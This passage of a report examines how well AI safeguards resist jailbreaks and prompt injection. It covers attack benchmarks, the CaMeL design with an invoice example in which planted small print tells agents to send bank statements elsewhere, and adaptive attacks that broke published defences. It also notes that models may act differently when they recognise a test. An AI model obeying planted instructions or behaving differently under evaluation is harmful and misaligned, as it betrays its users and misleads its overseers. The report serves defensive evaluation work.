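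Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of attacks that worked on several models in public competitions. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time on Fable 5.1, 4.8% on Opus 5 and 9.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rates for most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran with the company's filters for dangerous subjects but without its probes for planted instructions. The other companies' public services may have had extra safeguards.

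The benchmark changes as attackers find new methods. In July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In September, the rate was more than twice as high, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and Anthropic changed which model answered some requests.

Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this benchmark were in computer use, where the success rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding. The automated attacker, however, had far more success in coding, so these results don't establish whether screenshots are more dangerous to an agent than text. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

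### Limiting what an agent can do

Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. If some planted instructions will always get through, a service can at least limit the damage they cause.

The oldest way to do this is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The agent that compares office chairs has to open web pages, but it doesn't need the user's email or saved payment cards. Without access to those, even a planted instruction that works perfectly can do little more than distort the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies deploying agents use least privilege, run agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and keep records that help investigators after an incident.

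A service can also require a person to approve high-risk actions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends this for payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Approval works best when such actions are rare, because someone who has to approve 50 a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

Least privilege isn't enough when the task itself requires dangerous access. An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if a sandbox allows an agent to send email, a planted instruction can make the agent email private data to an attacker. The service then needs a rule based on where the email's contents and the recipient's address came from.

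### Keeping the plan apart from the data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces such rules. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. The planner, a language model, writes a plan from the user's request without access to untrusted data. The reader, also a language model, processes the untrusted data but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, records where each value came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

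The records of origin follow a simple principle. If the system calculates a new value from values a and b, the new value inherits the origins of both:

origins(new value) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)

A total calculated from a figure on a supplier's invoice and a tax rate in the user's settings has two origins, so any rule that restricts data from the supplier also applies to the total.

As an example, suppose that a user asks an agent to find the total in a scanned PDF invoice and email it to her accountant, Maria. Somewhere in the scan, small print tells AI systems to send the company's bank statements to another address. The system would work as follows:

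1. The planner receives the request and a list of tools, but not the PDF. It writes a short program that opens the file, gets the total as a number, looks up Maria's address in the user's contacts and sends the email.
2. The interpreter opens the PDF and labels everything in it as coming from the supplier.
3. The reader receives the page images and the question "What is the total?" It may well process the small print too, but it can't open the bank statements or send anything. The plan accepts only a number, so the interpreter rejects any other reply.
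4. The reader returns 1,240, and the interpreter labels this number as coming from the supplier.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks that the recipient's address comes from the user's contacts and that Maria may receive data from the invoice. Both are true, so it sends the email.

The planted instruction fails even if it completely controls the reader, because the plan has no step that opens the bank statements and the reader can't add one. If the plan had taken the recipient's address from the PDF, the rule in the last step would have stopped the email.

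The label covers the whole file, so this protection doesn't depend on detecting the instruction. It works the same whether or not a filter can read the small print, and whether the PDF has one page or 3,000. The same would apply to a screenshot or a video. This is a major advantage over filters and probes for long and multimodal inputs.

### Security gained and usefulness lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks along with planted instructions, while completing tasks about as well as before. The paper also rates CaMeL's balance between security and usefulness as much better than that of prompt warnings or further model training. CaMeL doesn't require access to a model's weights, so companies can use it with closed models.

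CaMeL's measured usefulness depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. The loss is small when the planner can predict the steps, as in the invoice example, and much larger when it can't. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool. Rules that are too strict block legitimate work or make the system ask for approval too often, while rules that are too loose can let data reach people who shouldn't have it.

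Long tasks make the rules harder to write. A comparison of chairs based on 200 web pages inherits 200 origins, so a rule that blocked anything influenced by a stranger would block the comparison itself. The system can safely show the comparison to the user, who asked for it, but if a page distorted it, the system can't tell which one. If one reader processes all the pages together, even an answer based on one page inherits all 200 origins. Reading each page separately keeps the origins precise, but requires more calls to the model and makes it harder to compare pages.

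*Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies a weakness in the plans, which are written in a restricted version of Python. Some features of Python make it hard to determine in advance how information will flow through a program. For example, an error can change which step runs next. A hostile document that causes an error, perhaps by leaving out a number the plan expects, can therefore influence the program without supplying any value for the interpreter to label. Stricter languages such as FlowCaml can check information flow before a program runs, but Python is more accessible to developers.

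### False facts and open-ended tasks

A record of where a value came from doesn't show whether it is true. If the small print in the invoice causes the reader to return 12,400 instead of 1,240, the number still has the right type and label, and Maria receives the wrong total. An attacker may not need to plant an instruction, since a supplier can print a false total on the invoice. The consequences are worse if the user asks the agent to pay the invoice and the bank details also come from the PDF. A strict rule would then block the payment, while a loose one would let the author of the PDF decide where the money goes.

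Giving the agent a trusted source to compare with helps. The second campaign that Mascellino describes used a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site, with hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake as legitimate when they had no trusted reference. When Zscaler also gave them the genuine site, no model rated the fake as legitimate. For the invoice, the agent could compare the total with the purchase order and the bank details with those from earlier payments. A new supplier has no earlier payments, so a person would have to confirm the bank details another way.

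The separation also fails when the plan depends on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a colleague's to-do list, the planner can't write the steps without reading the list. But if it does, anyone who can edit the list can influence the plan, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

One compromise is for the planner to write several branches in advance, so that the data determines only which one runs. An invoice might lead to "pay", "hold" or "ask the user", but never to "send the bank statements". The attacker can then choose only among actions the planner has allowed, although one of those, such as "pay", may be enough for the attack. This works less well for an agent that uses a browser, because it usually decides on each click after receiving a new screenshot. Even with only four choices at each of 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, too many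 to check for harmful combinations.

The licence scam Zscaler described shows the trade-off. If the user had asked only for a bug fix, the planner would probably not have included a payment, so the interpreter would have refused to make one. But it would also have refused to buy a genuine licence that the fix required. The agent would have to stop and ask the user, who may be no better than the agent at telling whether the documentation is real.

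## What current tests can and cannot show

When every attack in a test fails, as happened in Anthropic's test of its browser safeguards, either the defence is strong or the attacks were weak. Such a result supports conclusions only about inputs and attackers like those in the test.

### Lengths, modalities and attackers

In the table below, a fixed attack is one that researchers prepared in advance. An adaptive attacker keeps changing the attack in response to the defence.

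| Test | Longest inputs | Modalities | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, Chen and colleagues | 32,768 words | text | fixed |
| Split requests, Fu and colleagues | 64,000 tokens | text | fixed |
| Agents with padding, Hadeliya and colleagues | 200,000 tokens in most tests | text | fixed |
| Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues | over 900,000 tokens on average | text, cyberattacks only | fixed |
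| *MMJailBench* | short | text, images | fixed |
| *Omni-UBench* | mostly short | text, images, audio, video | fixed |
| Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues | no breakdown by length | text questions | adaptive, by people |

No test in the table used inputs that were both long and multimodal, although an hour of video is one of the easiest ways to fill a large context window. None of the tests on long text included an adaptive attacker. The only test near a million tokens covered one kind of misuse and surrounded the harmful requests only with code.

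Tests that vary length and modality separately don't measure their combined effect. The average recall of text filters fell by two-thirds as texts grew to 32,768 words, and omni-modal filters caught 42% of one set of harmful requests when they were presented as video alone. If the two effects were independent, a filter would catch about 14% of such requests in a long video. The true figure could be lower, because sampling may skip the harmful frames, or higher, because the filter could also detect the request from the soundtrack.

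### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

The strongest evidence against relying on fixed attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

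| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markers added to the prompt | 3 | over 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on something the attacker doesn't know | 2 | 95% for one; attackers got past the other in every trial |

Adaptive attacks sometimes had much higher success rates than fixed ones. Against one defence based on training, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Attackers who knew nothing about one check that relied on secrecy still beat it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

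Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Attackers targeting filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service would not normally reveal. The study was designed to test whether a defence could be broken, so it provides little evidence about how much an attack would cost. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

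Adaptive tests can be weak too. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. Kramár and colleagues first built an automated attacker that adjusted its jailbreaks after each attempt, but it was not significantly better than having a model rewrite each request once. A developer could therefore learn little more from an adaptive test than from a fixed one.

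Adaptive tests require far more computation when prompts are long. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. That adds up to 256 million tokens if each prompt has 1,000 tokens, and 256 billion if each has a million. Testers can avoid most of this computation by searching on short inputs and lengthening only the attacks that succeed, but they would then miss attacks that work only at great length.

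### No successes in 300 attempts

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be 1%. It may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. The next table gives the highest compatible rate for tests of different sizes, and what an attacker could expect from 1,000 attempts at that rate.

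| Failed attempts in the test | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

To limit that chance to 5%, a tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

The formula also assumes that the attacker's attempts resemble the tester's. If all 300 attempts were rewordings of one idea, they show that this idea probably fails, but almost nothing about other ideas. Running more fixed attempts cannot correct for this. Nasr and colleagues got their results because their attackers looked for methods that the original tests had left out.

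These limits affect the results of a large comparison published in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested leading models with combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful help with at least 75% of the requests in any one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The estimated costs of finding a universal jailbreak assume that the attacker has the researchers' tools and searches at random. For the two models for which the team found none, the cost is a lower bound from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

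| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be chance. The zeros are less informative, because with no successes in 1,000 random combinations, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million valid combinations, so 300,000 of them could still work.

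The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample. If it missed them equally often for every request, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so one that worked on nine out of ten would usually not count. This affects all four models, so it hardly changes their ranking, but a model with a zero may still be vulnerable to some very effective attacks.

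FAR.AI itself calls the result of Timm and colleagues' tests "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests left out agents and adaptive attacks. Some of the techniques turned the request into an image, but the researchers didn't report results by input length.

Claude Fable 5's recent history supports that caution. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model days after its June 2026 release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Users regained access on July 1, after a fix, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. FAR.AI's result of zero therefore describes the model after a serious weakness found by others had been fixed.

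### From minutes to hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models in cooperation with their developers. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in 10 minutes. On the second, finding one took more than seven hours and required a new method. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards.

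The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But AISI doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different companies, and it made only one search on each. If an expert has a constant chance per hour of finding a jailbreak in a given system, these two searches are compatible with a true improvement of anywhere between 1.1-fold and about 1,600-fold. The second system was very probably harder to break, but the size of the difference is almost unknown.

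Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. AISI usually found jailbreaks more easily for other subjects, and some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public competition, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each developer puts into its defences.

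AISI's newer results show that strong safeguards still fail. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 2026. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including in multi-turn agent tasks. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article, says that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, probably in the same test. Comparing this with the earlier seven hours doesn't show whether progress has slowed, because the subject and the system differ.

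The number of hours experts need to break a system may also become a less useful measure of its security. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool would need computing power and access to the model more than time or skill.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) lists this among the pressures already visible. This behaviour matters most for tests of refusal, because a model that detects an artificial request may be more careful than it would be with a real user. A separate filter isn't aware of being tested, but it may have learned the typical style of test questions.

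### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both fixed and adaptive jailbreak tests. The fixed set contains prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half come from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which helps show whether the training works on unfamiliar attacks. In the adaptive test, attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. This is a much better measure than an average, because an attacker may need only one success.

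Both tests leave out the classifiers that protect the public service, so they measure only refusal. The card describes Astra as more robust than its predecessor "including across longer trajectories", but the jailbreak section doesn't give results by input length. A separate test of harmful requests that combine text and images also has no breakdown by length.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for agents with safeguards on and off, including agents that receive screenshots, so it shows how much the safeguards add in those settings. The most detailed figures on very long inputs come from Kramár and colleagues' paper. They report that their findings informed the probes that now protect Gemini in public use, but the paper's error rates are for experimental probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A customer can't work out from these documents how well a current service would detect a harmful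 passage in a 900,000-token upload.

Old attacks also tend to make improvements between generations look larger than they are. OpenAI says it expected earlier models to do worse on its fixed set of prompts, which were designed to defeat them. The same problem affects a count from 0DIN, which collects and tests jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall of more than 90% surely reflects some real progress, but people develop jailbreaks against the models they can use, and nobody outside Anthropic's test programmes had spent much time with Fable 5. The count was also incomplete, because the model became unavailable during testing.

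OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain, but attackers can try repeatedly, so much still depends on the other layers of defense.

### Deterrence and proof

These results support two views of the field. On the optimistic view, defences are improving fast enough to deter most misuse. A breakable safeguard can still deter people if breaking it takes more money, skill or patience than they have. Needing seven hours of an expert's work, or $14,000 of automated search, would stop most people who act on impulse, and repeated attempts give the provider more chances to notice and suspend the account.

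This argument is good for the best-defended models and for subjects such as biological weapons. It is much weaker for misuse as a whole, because an attacker can choose another model. The $58 estimate for Grok 4.5 matters more to that attacker than the $14,000 estimate for Claude. AISI adds that anyone can cheaply remove the refusals of a model with public weights and switch off its filters. In its view, strong safeguards on the most capable models mainly give governments and companies time to prepare before similar abilities become widely available.

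The pessimistic view is that robustness remains unproved for the largest inputs. This view is hard to dismiss because Nasr and colleagues found that defences with excellent scores against fixed attacks failed almost completely against adaptive ones, and the long-text tests above used only fixed attacks.

Open-ended red-teaming has tested some attacks that the benchmarks miss. Red-teamers who are free to choose their inputs can choose long ones, and they have a strong incentive to do so if long inputs work better. Participants in Anthropic's programme scattered requests through harmless text, which led the company to replace its separate filters. But people tend to start with methods they know, and a million-token prompt or an hour-long video takes much longer to prepare and run than a paragraph. If few attempts used such inputs, a low overall success rate is weak evidence that models resist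 them.

The optimistic view of safeguards is supported for short text requests on a few subjects and a few models, but there is no good basis yet for extending it to long or multimodal inputs. Safeguards may still work there. Providers may have run tests that they haven't published, and very long inputs can also hinder attackers, because some models handle long tasks badly. But dilution, skipped frames and mismatched inputs are specific reasons to expect weaker protection, so anyone who claims that a safeguard works equally well at every length should have to show it.

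A large provider could afford a basic test. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of harmless hour-long videos, the provider would have to run it on about 3,000 of them without a false alarm. At Google's default rate, those videos come to about a billion tokens, a tenth of what a service with 10 million daily requests of 1,000 tokens processes in a day. Measuring recall would take fewer videos, but they would have to vary in subject, in where the harmful part appears, and in whether the harm is in the picture, the speech or the combination. The main expense would be paying skilled people to spend weeks attacking the filter with long recordings.
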